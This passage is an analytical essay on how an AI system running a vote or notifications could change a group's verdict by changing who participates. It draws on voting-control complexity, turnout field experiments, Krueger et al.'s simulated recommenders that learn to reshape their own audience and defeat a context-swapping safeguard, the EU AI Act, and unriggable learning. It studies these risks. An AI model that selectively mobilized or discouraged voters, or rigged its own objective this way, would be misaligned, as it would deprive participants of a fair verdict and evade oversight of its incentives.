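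Control is easy under *plurality*, where each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. To elect someone, the chairman adds that candidate's supporters or removes the leader's supporters, which only requires counting votes. Control is hard under *Condorcet voting*, which elects the candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way contest. Suppose the chairman's candidate is narrowly losing to both Dana and Eli. Adding a voter who ranks Dana first, the chairman's candidate second and Eli third helps against Eli but hurts against Dana. With many candidates, each new voter helps in some contests and hurts in others, so the chairman has to find a combination of voters that lets the candidate win every contest.

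It also matters whether the aim is to elect a particular candidate or only to prevent one from winning. The table covers five voting rules. *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming* (Polyakovskiy, Berghammer and Neumann, 2014) collects the results for four of them. *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting* (Menton and Singh, 2018) provides the results for the fifth, Schulze voting, which the Wikimedia Foundation has used. All the results concern deleting voters, and "hard" means NP-hard.

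| Rule | Who wins | Electing a candidate | Blocking a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | Easy | Easy |
| Approval | Most approvals, with voters approving as many as they like | Hard | Easy |
| Condorcet | Beats every other candidate in two-way contests | Hard | Easy |
| Maximin | Best result in their worst two-way contest | Hard | Hard |
| Schulze | Strongest chains of two-way victories | Hard | Hard |

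Small changes to a voting rule can determine whether it is easy or hard to elect someone by adding or deleting voters. Lin examined rules under which each voter approves exactly *k* candidates. Adding and deleting voters are both easy if *k* is 1 or 2. If *k* is 3, adding voters is still easy but deleting them is hard, and if *k* is 4 or more, both are hard.

The difficulty of control also depends on how voters arrive. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (2017), even plurality can be hard to control if adding one voter brings in others, as might happen when friends vote together. But *Coalition Tactics* (Barr, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) found that adding or deleting voters to help a coalition is easy in elections where parties win seats in proportion to their votes.

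Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2008), in *Hybrid Elections Broaden Complexity-Theoretic Resistance to Control*, combined several voting rules into one that is hard to control in all twenty standard ways, although its winner is still easy to compute. They built the rule for this purpose, and nobody uses it.

### Why this difficulty offers weak protection

NP-hardness is a worst-case property. If NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, as most computer scientists assume, then some large elections are hard to control, but a typical election may still be easy to control. Bartholdi and colleagues warned about this themselves.

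The hard cases usually require many candidates. With two options, plurality and Condorcet voting both become majority rule, and the chairman only has to count. With three, there are six ways to rank them, so the chairman only has to decide how many people with each ranking to add. A computer can check all the combinations in time that grows fairly slowly with the number of voters. There are exceptions when some people have more votes than others, as shareholders do. For example, Faliszewski and colleagues proved that Borda count is then hard to control even with three candidates. But complexity gives little protection to a group that gives each member one vote on a handful of policies.

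Even hard problems are often manageable in practice. Polyakovskiy and colleagues reformulated several NP-hard control problems for a commercial optimization program and tested them on elections from a public collection. They report that an ordinary personal computer solved every case optimally and fairly quickly.

A chairman may not need the best solution. The hard question is usually whether some small number of voters is enough, but someone who can easily send many reminders doesn't have to keep the number small. For several rules that are hard to control exactly, Faliszewski and colleagues found fast methods that come within a guaranteed factor of the smallest number of voters. It may also be enough to stop one option from winning. The forum system would gain from any result in which the difficult policy loses, and under approval and Condorcet voting it is easy to find which voters to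 remove to block an option.

Xia shows that an outsider can get some idea of how many votes control takes without doing any computation. He considers elections with a fixed number of options in which *n* people's votes are drawn independently from the same distribution. When *n* is large, the number of votes an outsider has to add or delete is almost always zero, roughly proportional to √*n*, roughly proportional to *n*, or infinite (no number is enough). With two equally popular options, the margin is typically around √*n*, so in an election with a million voters about a thousand extra votes could be decisive. If one option has 60% support in the same election, the margin is about 200,000. Xia concludes that computational complexity is "not a strong barrier" to strategic behaviour, though his theorem doesn't give a minimum election size for the result to hold.

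Uncertainty about how people will vote probably protects elections better than complexity does. The chairman in these models knows everyone's preferences, which Bartholdi and colleagues call a deliberately conservative assumption. A real system has to predict those preferences. If its predictions are right 80% of the time, out of every 100 people it brings to the polls, 80 vote for B and 20 for A, so B gains 60 votes on A. To overcome a lead of 100, the system needs about 170 extra voters on average instead of 101. Prediction errors increase the number of voters the system needs, but they don't prevent control, and the protection weakens as prediction improves.

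### The participation axiom

Voting theory does have a principle about taking part, the *participation axiom*. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) defines it as the requirement that no voter ever be worse off for having voted. If *R* is a set of ballots that includes person *i*'s, and *R* − *i* is the same set without it, then *i* must like the result *f*(*R*) at least as much as *f*(*R* − *i*).

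Several well-known rules violate this, including instant runoff. Suppose four people rank A first, B second and C third, five people rank them B, C, A, and six people rank C first. A is eliminated, its four votes go to B, and B beats C by 9 to 6. Now two more people arrive who rank the options A, B, C. A has six first places, B has five and C has six, so B is eliminated. Its five votes go to C, which beats A by 11 to 6, so the newcomers' votes have changed the winner from their second choice to their last.

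Fishburn and Brams discovered this problem in instant runoff and called it the *no-show paradox*. Moulin later proved that it affects every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, provided there are at least four options and 25 voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters used a program that searches for logical contradictions to reduce the number of voters to 12. This is the lowest possible number, because the program also constructed a rule without the paradox for four options and up to 11 voters. With only three options, some of these rules avoid the paradox. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, proved that those whose result stays the same when every ballot is duplicated are all versions of maximin.

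The participation axiom guarantees that a person won't regret having voted, but it doesn't protect anyone else from the effects of that choice. In the vote among 1,000 people, the 120 extra voters who respond to the reminders all prefer B, and B wins. Majority rule satisfies the axiom, and these voters have no reason to regret voting. A's supporters lose, but the axiom doesn't compare their result with the one they would have had if the 120 had stayed home.

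The axiom also doesn't help people whom a system discourages from voting. Suppose the system gives A's supporters a twenty-minute form and many of them give up. The axiom implies that none of them would have got a worse result by completing the form. It doesn't account for the twenty minutes, and it doesn't stop the system from making the form longer.

If anything, the axiom makes an outsider's work easier. Under a rule that satisfies it, adding a voter whose first choice is B can never make B lose an election B would otherwise have won. Under instant runoff, extra supporters can sometimes make their favourite lose, so an outsider has to be more careful. Choosing a rule because it treats voters well may therefore also make selective mobilization more predictable.

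A voting rule can completely stop an outsider from changing the result through participation only if it gives the same result whoever takes part. Ann and Ben disagree, so such a rule would have to overrule one of them even when that person voted alone. No rule that responds to the people who vote can therefore prevent this manipulation by itself. Any protection has to limit either the system's ability to change who participates or what it can gain by doing so.

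## How far platforms and AI systems can change who takes part

Whether a system can change participation enough to change a verdict is an empirical question. In simulations, recommender systems have changed their own audiences without being instructed to. In field experiments, online messages have changed voter turnout, mostly by less than half a percentage point.

### A recommender that changes its own audience

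*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender system whose operator judges it by how well it predicts users' clicks. The system can raise its score by predicting better, but also by driving away users who are hard to predict, which the operator didn't intend.

Let *x* be a type of user and *y* the article that user clicks. *Covariate shift* is a change in P(*x*), the mix of users, so it corresponds to composition change. *Concept shift* is a change in P(*y* | *x*), what a given type of user clicks, and corresponds to within-person change. When a news site starts running inflammatory stories, covariate shift occurs if its moderate readers leave, and concept shift occurs if they stay and acquire a taste for the stories. Either can make a recommender more accurate, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which one did.

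The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty, *g<sub>x</sub>*, and an interest in each type of article, *W<sub>x,y</sub>*. Every step goes as follows:

1. A user arrives. The more loyal a user type is, the more likely the user is to belong to it.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts what the user will click and puts one type of article, *ŷ*, at the top.
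3. The user clicks an article according to their interests, and the network trains on that click.
4. The loyalty and interests of that user type change:

*g<sub>x</sub>* ← *g<sub>x</sub>* + 0.03 *W<sub>x,ŷ</sub>*

*W<sub>x,ŷ</sub>* ← *W<sub>x,ŷ</sub>* + 0.003, after which the type's interests are rescaled

Users become more likely to return if they like the top article and less likely if they dislike it. They also grow more interested in whatever they see at the top, whether or not they liked it before.

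A network trained only on the next click is not rewarded for influencing which users arrive later. The researchers therefore added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and copies the successful ones. Each of 20 recommenders had its own copy of the user population. Every ten steps, copies of the most accurate fifth replaced the least accurate fifth. A recommender whose earlier choices had left it with predictable users scored well and was more likely to be copied, even though it had not been trained to plan ahead.

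Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, using the same random seeds with and without population-based training. With it, accuracy rose faster, users' interests and the mix of users changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The user base typically narrowed to a single type after a few hundred steps.

The collapse is weak evidence about real platforms, because the update rules make the audience change under any recommender. The experiment tests whether selecting for accuracy speeds up that change, and the result depends on the settings. Selecting for accuracy sped it up when the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests. In the main experiment, loyalty was set to change at ten times the rate of interests, so the simulated users were quicker to leave than to develop new interests.

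### Why the safeguard failed

The researchers proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that a learner that makes its environment easier doesn't stay there to benefit.

They first tried it on simpler problems. In one, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it one point at the next step. An agent trained only for immediate reward should always defect, so cooperation is a sign that it has learned to give up immediate reward for later reward. Ordinary training almost never led to cooperation, but population-based training often did when there were many agents. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level, though cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with only ten agents.

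In the recommender simulation, context swapping made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping is unsuited to the problem because, as the copies diverge, each has a different audience, and a recommender that suits one audience performs badly with another. A safeguard can therefore pass a test of the general incentive but fail in a system whose users come and go.

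The recommender in this experiment had a single hidden layer of 100 units, so the results are limited evidence of what current systems can do. The experiment was an early demonstration of a mechanism that later work also explored. Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender, described earlier, also has separate variables for users' loyalty and their interests.

### Facebook's election-day messages

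*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes the first of two very large Facebook experiments on turnout. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, the experiment randomly divided American adults who opened Facebook into three groups. About 60 million saw a message at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote. It had a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had pressed it, and the faces of up to six friends who had done so. Another 611,000 saw the same message without the faces, and 613,000 saw no message.

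The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records instead of relying on self-reported voting. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw a message with their friends' faces than among those who saw no message, with a standard error of 0.17 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.72 points. The message without faces had an estimated effect of 0.00 points, but the standard error was 0.28, so an effect of half a point in either direction remains possible.

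In the running example, B's supporters receive a plain reminder with the date and instructions. The 2010 message most like that reminder had no measurable effect, which is a problem for the example. The effect that was measured seems to have come from social pressure.

The message also affected people who never saw it. For each close friend who received the version with faces, a user was about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. Facebook users who rarely interacted with each other had no detectable effect on each other's turnout. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends, together about 0.14% of the voting-age population. In selective mobilization, reminders sent only to B's supporters therefore also affect their friends' turnout. This spillover multiplies B's gain if close friends mostly agree about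 politics, but otherwise some of the extra votes go to A.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. They expected a smaller effect because more people vote in presidential elections anyway, and many campaigns already contact those who don't. Among 15 million users matched to voting records in 13 states, turnout was 74.08% for those assigned to see both a banner and posts about friends who had voted, and 73.91% for those assigned to neither. The 0.17-point difference could easily be chance, since its confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.40. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 raised the estimate to 0.24 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44.

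Adjusting for past voting is a standard way to reduce noise, so the replication supports the original finding, but only weakly. The untreated group had only about 150,000 people, because Facebook wanted most users to have the same experience. The 2012 estimate also includes people who may not have logged in. If the effect occurred only among those who logged in, it was about 0.35 points, close to the 2010 figure. Jones and colleagues estimate 270,000 extra votes, including those of friends. They assume that the messages worked equally well in the 37 states without usable records.

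Text messages have effects of about the same size. PoliSciData, a political science website, summarizes a trial with more than three million people during the 2019 European Parliament election in Sweden. A short text reminder raised turnout by 0.3 percentage points, with a spillover effect about half that size on other household members and no effect on colleagues.

Online campaigns don't always work, however. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three randomized trials of advertisements meant to register people from under-registered groups. The advertisements reached many people and got fairly high engagement, but the researchers found no effect on registrations. Engagement is therefore a poor guide to whether a campaign is changing who participates.

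### Opposite effects on two sides

Facebook sent its messages to almost everyone, so the experiments show that a platform can raise turnout, but not whether it can do so for one side only. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to answering that question. In the eight months before the 2020 presidential election, Acronym, a left-leaning organization, spent $8.9 million on online ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states. It withheld the ads from a random set of voters. The researchers compared the turnout of 1,711,547 people assigned to the campaign with that of 287,735 people in the control group. On average, each treated person received 754 ad impressions.

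Each voter had a modelled Trump support score from 0 to 100, and the campaign targeted people between 30 and 70.

| Group | Effect on turnout (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Biden leaners (scores of 30 to 40) | +0.4 | 0.2 |
| Trump leaners (scores of 60 to 70) | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The campaign had no detectable effect on total turnout, but turnout rose slightly among Biden leaners and seems to have fallen slightly among Trump leaners. If these estimates are right, an official who monitored only total turnout would not have noticed that the electorate had become more favourable to Biden.

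The evidence for this is fairly weak. The gap between the two groups was 0.7 points, with a confidence interval from zero to 1.4 points. The researchers also compared effects by age, race, gender, party registration and how close the state had been in 2016, which made it more likely that one comparison would look significant by chance. They had planned to measure partisanship by party registration, but it was missing for 72% of the sample. They switched to the support scores after seeing early voting data, though before seeing final turnout. They also had to exclude everyone over 55 because records were lost. All the researchers had worked for Acronym as employees or contractors during the election cycle, which they disclose.

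Even if the estimates are exactly right, the campaign gained few votes this way. Suppose there are 100,000 people in each group of leaners, a score of 35 means a 35% chance of preferring Trump, and nobody changes their mind. Among Biden leaners, the campaign brings out 400 more voters, of whom 260 vote for Biden and 140 for Trump. Among Trump leaners, 300 fewer people vote, so Trump loses 195 votes and Biden loses 105. Biden's net gain is 210 votes from 200,000 people. With perfect predictions, the gain would have been 700.

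These advertisements also weren't designed to leave opinions unchanged. A Trump leaner might have stayed home because the advertisements lowered their opinion of Trump, or because they lost enthusiasm without changing their opinion of him. Aggarwal and colleagues had no data on how people voted, so they couldn't tell which had happened. A constraint that protects preferences would miss only the loss of enthusiasm, and only if enthusiasm isn't part of what it protects.

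PoliSciData's *Nudging Democrats to Cross Over* describes a later experiment aimed more directly at changing who takes part. Hayley Cohen and Daniel Markovits tested whether a mobilization campaign could get Democratic-leaning voters to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 Republican primary, and the campaign did raise turnout in the primary.

### Messages to everyone can change the mix too

A system can change the composition of an electorate without choosing its targets by predicted vote. In *Get Out the Vote interventions increase inequality in voter turnout*, Enos and Fowler (2014) describe their study with Lynn Vavreck of 24 experiments on 1.2 million voters, in which campaigners knocked on doors, made phone calls or sent letters. The researchers estimated how likely each person was to vote without being contacted and checked whether the effect of contact on turnout varied with that likelihood.

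On average, contact had a larger effect on people who were already likely to vote. In one experiment, it raised turnout by about 2 percentage points among the least likely voters and nearly 12 among the most likely. In the United States, likely voters are older, whiter, wealthier and more conservative than people who seldom vote. Enos and Fowler conclude that these campaigns widen the gap between the two groups.

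Tomas-Valiente, Cinar and colleagues (2025), in *Do get-out-the-vote interventions really increase turnout inequality?*, dispute the conclusion that these interventions increase inequality in turnout. They reanalysed 122 experiments with 256 treatments and found that mobilization works best on people with a middling chance of voting. Campaigners find it easier to reach regular voters, but most of them would vote anyway. The pattern was clear in the United States but absent elsewhere.

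They also point out that a campaign can affect regular voters more and still make the electorate more representative. In their example, half of all citizens have only a 10% chance of voting, and a campaign raises everyone's chance by 6 points.

| Share of citizens | Turnout before | Turnout after | Share of voters before | Share of voters after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 16% | 16.7% | 22.2% |
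| 20% | 30% | 36% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 15% | 50% | 56% | 25.0% | 23.3% |
| 10% | 70% | 76% | 23.3% | 21.1% |
| 5% | 90% | 96% | 15.0% | 13.3% |

The least likely voters become a larger share of the voters because six points is more than half of their original turnout but only a fifteenth of the most likely voters'. Their share would still grow, from 16.7% to 18.5%, if the effect rose steadily from 2 points in the lowest group to 4 in the highest.

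Tomas-Valiente and colleagues find that, on average across the 256 treatments, mobilization reduces inequality in turnout. Their results come from conference slides that haven't been peer reviewed, but the arithmetic in the table doesn't depend on them. A message leaves the mix of voters unchanged only if it multiplies every group's turnout by the same factor. If turnout in the lowest group rose by a fifth, from 10% to 12%, turnout in the highest group would have to rise from 90% to 108%. A successful turnout campaign will therefore normally change the mix of voters, which can affect the verdict only if the groups want different things.

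Messages that aren't about turnout can also affect it. Cao and Athey (2024), in *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, told some of the 14,000 voters in an experiment about the bipartisan oversight of the electoral process before the 2022 US midterm elections. Trust in the election rose by 5 points, but turnout fell by 1.4 points, especially among moderate Republicans. Cao and Athey suggest that people who trusted the process felt less need to take part in it.

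A message like this is a hard case for rules about beliefs. If the message is accurate, it passes Kanwal and Tran's rule against increasing factual error, and it need not change anyone's view of the candidates. But it still makes the electorate slightly less Republican if those who stay home would mostly have voted Republican.

### How large a lead could these effects overturn?

In the vote among 1,000 people, the reminders raised turnout among B's supporters by 30 percentage points, about 77 times the 0.39-point effect of Facebook's message in 2010. Even in the close version of that vote, reversing the result takes 11 more voters for B, a 2.2-point increase in turnout among B's supporters. An effect the size of Facebook's would add about two voters.

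The same effect can matter more in a larger group, because close contests there have smaller margins relative to the number of voters. Suppose a million people can vote, they are almost evenly divided between A and B, and a system knows everyone's preference. It sends mobilizing messages only to B's roughly 500,000 supporters and, in the last row, also discourages A's supporters.

| Effect size taken from | Swing in votes | As a share of votes cast at 50% turnout | As a share of votes cast at 5% turnout |
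|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook 2012 (+0.24 points) | 1,200 | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| Facebook 2010 (+0.39 points) | 1,950 | 0.39% | 3.9% |
| Acronym 2020 (+0.4 and −0.3 points) | 3,500 | 0.7% | 7% |

At 50% turnout, 500,000 people vote. By Xia's rule of thumb, the margin between two equally popular options is typically around 700 votes, so any of these effects would usually be enough to change the result. If A led by 51% to 49%, the margin would be 10,000 votes, and none of these effects would change it.

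The last column matters more for consultations about AI, since these are likely to have much lower turnout than a national election. When only 50,000 people vote, 1,950 extra votes can overturn a lead of nearly four percentage points. The column assumes that a message raises turnout by as many percentage points when turnout is 5% as it does in a national election, which may not be true. The effect could be smaller, because most people in such a group would be unlikely voters, who often respond less. But it could also be larger, because a consultation gets little publicity and people may hear about it only through one notification.

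A platform that runs the vote has stronger tools than a message. Facebook couldn't change the length of the queue at a polling station, but a platform running its own vote can decide how long the form is, when it closes and which users see it. The field experiments measure what a platform can do in an election someone else runs, so they probably understate what it could do in its own.

### Mobilization compared with persuasion

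A system could also change a verdict by persuading people rather than by changing who takes part. Constraints that protect preferences would matter less if persuasion were hard and mobilization easy, but for online advertising both seem to be hard. *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022) reports an experiment that randomized Facebook and Instagram advertisements by ZIP code during the 2018 midterm elections in Florida. A Democratic-leaning group produced the advertisements to increase the Democratic vote share, and people saw them more than 1.1 million times. The estimated effects on vote share were very small. Since vote share depends on both whom people choose and who turns out, the result suggests that the advertisements did little to change either.

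Aggarwal and colleagues cite a review of field experiments which similarly found that campaign contact in general had very small effects on vote choice, mostly indistinguishable from zero.

The 0.39-point effect that Bond and colleagues detected does not show that mobilization is more effective than persuasion. American voting records show who voted but not how, so researchers can measure turnout for millions of individuals but must rely on surveys or area totals to measure vote choice. A persuasion effect of a few tenths of a point would be hard to detect in such data, even though a converted voter moves the margin twice as far as a mobilized one.

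Hill, Hopkins and Huber (2021), in *Not by turnout alone*, combined local election results with the turnout records of 37 million registered voters in six key US states to explain the change in results between the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections. Persuasion and composition were both important, and the balance varied by state. People who voted in both elections and switched sides were particularly important in Ohio, Michigan and Pennsylvania, where the swing to the Republicans was largest. These figures cover every cause of change, including the candidates themselves and the ordinary turnover of voters, so they don't measure what a campaign or platform can achieve. But they show that the composition term in the earlier decomposition can be large enough to matter in a national election.

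AI systems may alter the comparison between effects on votes and effects on turnout, because they can hold a conversation with each person instead of showing everyone the same advertisement. The experiments described here tested fixed messages, advertisements and human campaigners, so they don't show which of the two such conversations would change more.

### Ability and intent

In the field experiments, people chose the messages, and their intentions predicted the effects poorly. Acronym set out to persuade but may have changed who voted. Cao and Athey's message raised trust but lowered turnout. A change in who takes part is therefore not good evidence that a person or AI system was trying to cause it.

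Krueger and colleagues offer more precise terms for AI systems. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* if the training method would lead a capable enough system to learn the behaviour, and *pursued* if the system actually does it. In the forum example, the incentive to remind B's supporters is present because B is easier to satisfy. Whether it is revealed depends on how the developer trains the system. In the simulation, adding population-based training revealed a hidden incentive, although the measure of success stayed the same.

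A developer who sees no interference with participation can't conclude that the system has no incentive to interfere, because the system may be too weak to act on one. In the recommender simulation, population-based training increased the change in users only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, it was associated with less change. So a test on a weaker version of a system could miss the problem.

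The evidence that platforms can change who takes part and the evidence that AI systems can have an incentive to do so come from different settings. The Facebook and Acronym experiments changed, or appeared to change, turnout among real people, but people had designed the campaigns. Krueger and colleagues' recommenders changed their audience because training favoured it, but the audience was simulated and its members were clicking on articles, not voting. None of these studies shows an AI system steering real people's participation to get a verdict that would be easier to satisfy.

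## Wider constraints on the choice to take part and on the verdict

The constraints examined so far protect what people think about the options, and an obvious remedy is to protect their other mental states too. The choice to vote depends on how much people care about the result, whether they expect their vote to matter and whether they remember the date, all of which are mental states. A constraint that covered every mental state would therefore seem to stop a system from talking anyone into voting or out of it. If so, the earlier constraints miss manipulation of who votes only because they are too narrow.

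This is probably the best objection to the argument. A wider constraint would catch some things that a narrower one misses, such as a message that makes A's supporters feel voting is pointless. But it would still miss some ways of changing who votes, and it would prevent some that most people want.

### Obstacles outside anyone's mind

Whether people take part also depends on the outside world. Suppose an AI system maintains the list of registered voters in the vote among 1,000 people. It wrongly marks 101 of the 300 A supporters who would have voted as duplicates. They know the date, want to vote and try to, but the platform rejects their ballots. Losing those votes is just enough to make B win. The constraint on mental states has nothing to detect until after the ballots are rejected.

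Choosing whom to ask bypasses people's minds even more completely. For example, a system could swap the models on Freedman's jury without anyone knowing.

Queues and forms are less clear cases. Someone who sees a two-hour queue and goes home is acting on a belief about how long voting will take, so the queue did affect their decision through what they believed. But the belief is true, so a rule against misleading people doesn't help. Sometimes an obstacle also stops people from voting without any decision on their part, for example if the polls close while they are still in the queue.

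The strictest rule from the one-person model forbids any change in the probability of any future mental state. It would prevent the system from lengthening a form from two minutes to twenty, because a frustrated person is in a different state of mind from a satisfied one. For the same reason, it would also prevent the system from shortening a form that was already too long. This reply therefore fully answers the objection for deletions and for the choice of whom to ask, but only partly for queues and forms.

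### The cost of protecting the wish to vote

A constraint that forbids a system to affect anyone's wish to vote also forbids ordinary reminders, such as the Swedish text message described earlier.

A defender of the constraint could accept this. Human officials could send the reminders, and the AI system could be barred from contacting voters at all. That is reasonable for a national election, which has officials and plenty of publicity, but harder to arrange for a consultation on a platform where the AI system already runs the notifications.

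The defender could instead allow plain information and forbid pressure. This would help somewhat, because social pressure seems to have produced the effect in the 2010 Facebook experiment. But the reminder in the running example is plain information, so it would be allowed. Plain information may also matter most in a little-publicized consultation, because people can't vote if they don't know a vote is happening.

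### A skew that no individual experiences

Each of B's supporters may be glad to get a reminder. It is true and useful, and the recipient would have asked for it. Nothing is wrong with any single message, but the system sends none to A's supporters. The skew exists only in the pattern of who gets a reminder.

Suppose a reminder would raise turnout from 50% to 80% on either side:

| Policy | A's supporters receive | B's supporters receive | Votes for A and B |
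|---|---|---|---|
| No reminders | Nothing | Nothing | 300 to 200 |
| Reminders to everyone | A reminder | A reminder | 480 to 320 |
| Reminders to B's supporters only | Nothing | A reminder | 300 to 320 |

The selective policy treats A's supporters exactly as a policy of reminding nobody would, and B's supporters exactly as a policy of reminding everybody would. A constraint that checks people one at a time and allows both of those policies must therefore also allow the selective one, no matter how many mental states the constraint covers.

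The proof assumes that people respond only to what they receive themselves. In practice they talk to their friends, so selective reminders might affect some people in ways that neither of the other policies would. A very strict constraint could detect that spillover, but it would still miss the main effect.

A defender could say that A's supporters have a complaint because only the other side got reminders. That seems right, but the complaint compares how the system treats different people, so a rule that took it into account would be a rule about the group. This is the most general reply, since it applies even to a system that can only send accurate messages.

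### What the EU AI Act covers

Two provisions of the European Union's AI Act might apply to a true reminder sent to only one side. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative systems, whatever their subject. Point 8(b) of Annex III, a list of high-risk uses, covers systems intended to influence elections.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the wording of the ban. It applies only if all these conditions hold:

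- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The reminder clearly meets only the third condition, since 120 people vote who would otherwise have stayed home. It leaves them better informed and doesn't deceive them. A's supporters lose the vote, but nobody has impaired their decisions. It is also doubtful that losing a vote counts as significant harm, which includes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

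The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the ban in Article 5(1)(a) doesn't require any human to have intended the deception. It could therefore cover a system that learned by itself to deceive voters. But the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* call for a narrow reading, partly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban protects people's ability to decide for themselves, so it has much the same gap as a preference-preservation constraint.

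Point 8(b) comes closer to covering the reminder. It applies to AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or people's voting behaviour. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), voting behaviour includes whether people vote at all. The guidelines also give redrawing constituency boundaries, which voting theorists class as a form of control, as an example of influencing an outcome by other means.

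The provision applies only if the system's intended purpose, as its provider defines it, is to influence the election or people's voting behaviour, and people are directly exposed to its output. The table applies the draft guidelines to several cases.

| What the system does | High-risk under point 8(b)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sends true reminders only to B's supporters in a national referendum, as its provider intends | Probably | Its purpose is to affect turnout, and voters see its output |
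| Sends the same reminders in a platform's own vote | Probably not | The draft refers to elections and referenda from local to European level |
| Learns to send them in a referendum, though its provider never intended this | Probably not | An incidental effect on voting is not enough |
| Tells volunteers which of B's supporters to visit | Unclear | Voters meet the volunteers and never see the system's output |
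| Tells anyone who asks when and where to vote | No | It gives neutral information |

A selective reminder probably wouldn't be exempt just because its wording is neutral. The draft excludes neutral information services because they aren't intended to influence an election, but a system that picks recipients by their predicted vote is intended to do so. Providers can sometimes claim an exemption for minor tasks, but not if the system profiles people, and predicting their votes would probably count as profiling.

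However, the draft doesn't distinguish selective mobilization from a general turnout drive, because a system built to raise everyone's turnout would also be intended to affect turnout. A high-risk classification requires the provider to assess and reduce the system's risks, but it doesn't forbid either kind of system. The draft also describes political influence within existing law as legitimate.

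The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) recommends covering systems that analyse voters when their output feeds directly into attempts to influence those voters. This might include the volunteers' list. It also recommends excluding systems that maintain lists of eligible voters, because their purpose is administrative, though it acknowledges that errors could affect participation. If the Commission followed that advice, a system that wrongly deleted 101 of A's supporters would not be high-risk under this point.

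The ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. The rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027 under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026. A system already on the market by then will generally come under them only if its design changes significantly afterward. The European Partnership for Democracy expects final guidelines by the end of 2026.

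### Unriggable and uninfluenceable processes

A constraint could instead protect the verdict itself, regardless of how a system might change it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions of this kind for an AI agent that learns its reward function while already trying to maximize it. Such an agent's actions can affect what it learns. A system that serves a group's verdict and also runs the vote is in the same position.

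Let *h* be a complete history of what the agent does and observes. A learning process assigns a probability to each possible reward function *R*, given *h*. Averaging the reward functions with these probabilities as weights gives the expected reward function, E[*R* | *h*]. The process is *unriggable* if

Σ<sub>*h*</sub> P(*h* | *π*) E[*R* | *h*] is the same for every policy *π*.

In an unriggable process, nothing the agent does can change which reward function it should expect to end up with. The full definition requires this at every stage, given what has happened so far. When a group is choosing between A and B, this means the agent can't change the probability that A wins.

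A process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the world, and the agent merely finds out what those facts are. Let *μ* be a possible world, described fully enough to include what each person would answer if asked. There must then be fixed probabilities P(*R* | *μ*) such that

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> P(*R* | *μ*) P(*μ* | *h*).

In an uninfluenceable learning process, the agent's experience can change how likely it thinks each world is, but not which reward function is correct in that world. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to pursue a goal that someone put in an envelope an hour ago. If the goal is instead whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the goal itself. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

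### A child asks one parent for career advice

In the paper's main example, a child can ask only one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and that parent's answer decides the child's career. Success is easier as a banker, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". Whether the child can manipulate the result depends on what the parents might say.

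| What the child knows in advance | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

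If the parents agree, asking either one reveals the same fact about the world. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get either answer by choosing whom to ask. This changes neither parent's mind, so it would not break a constraint that protected both parents' opinions.

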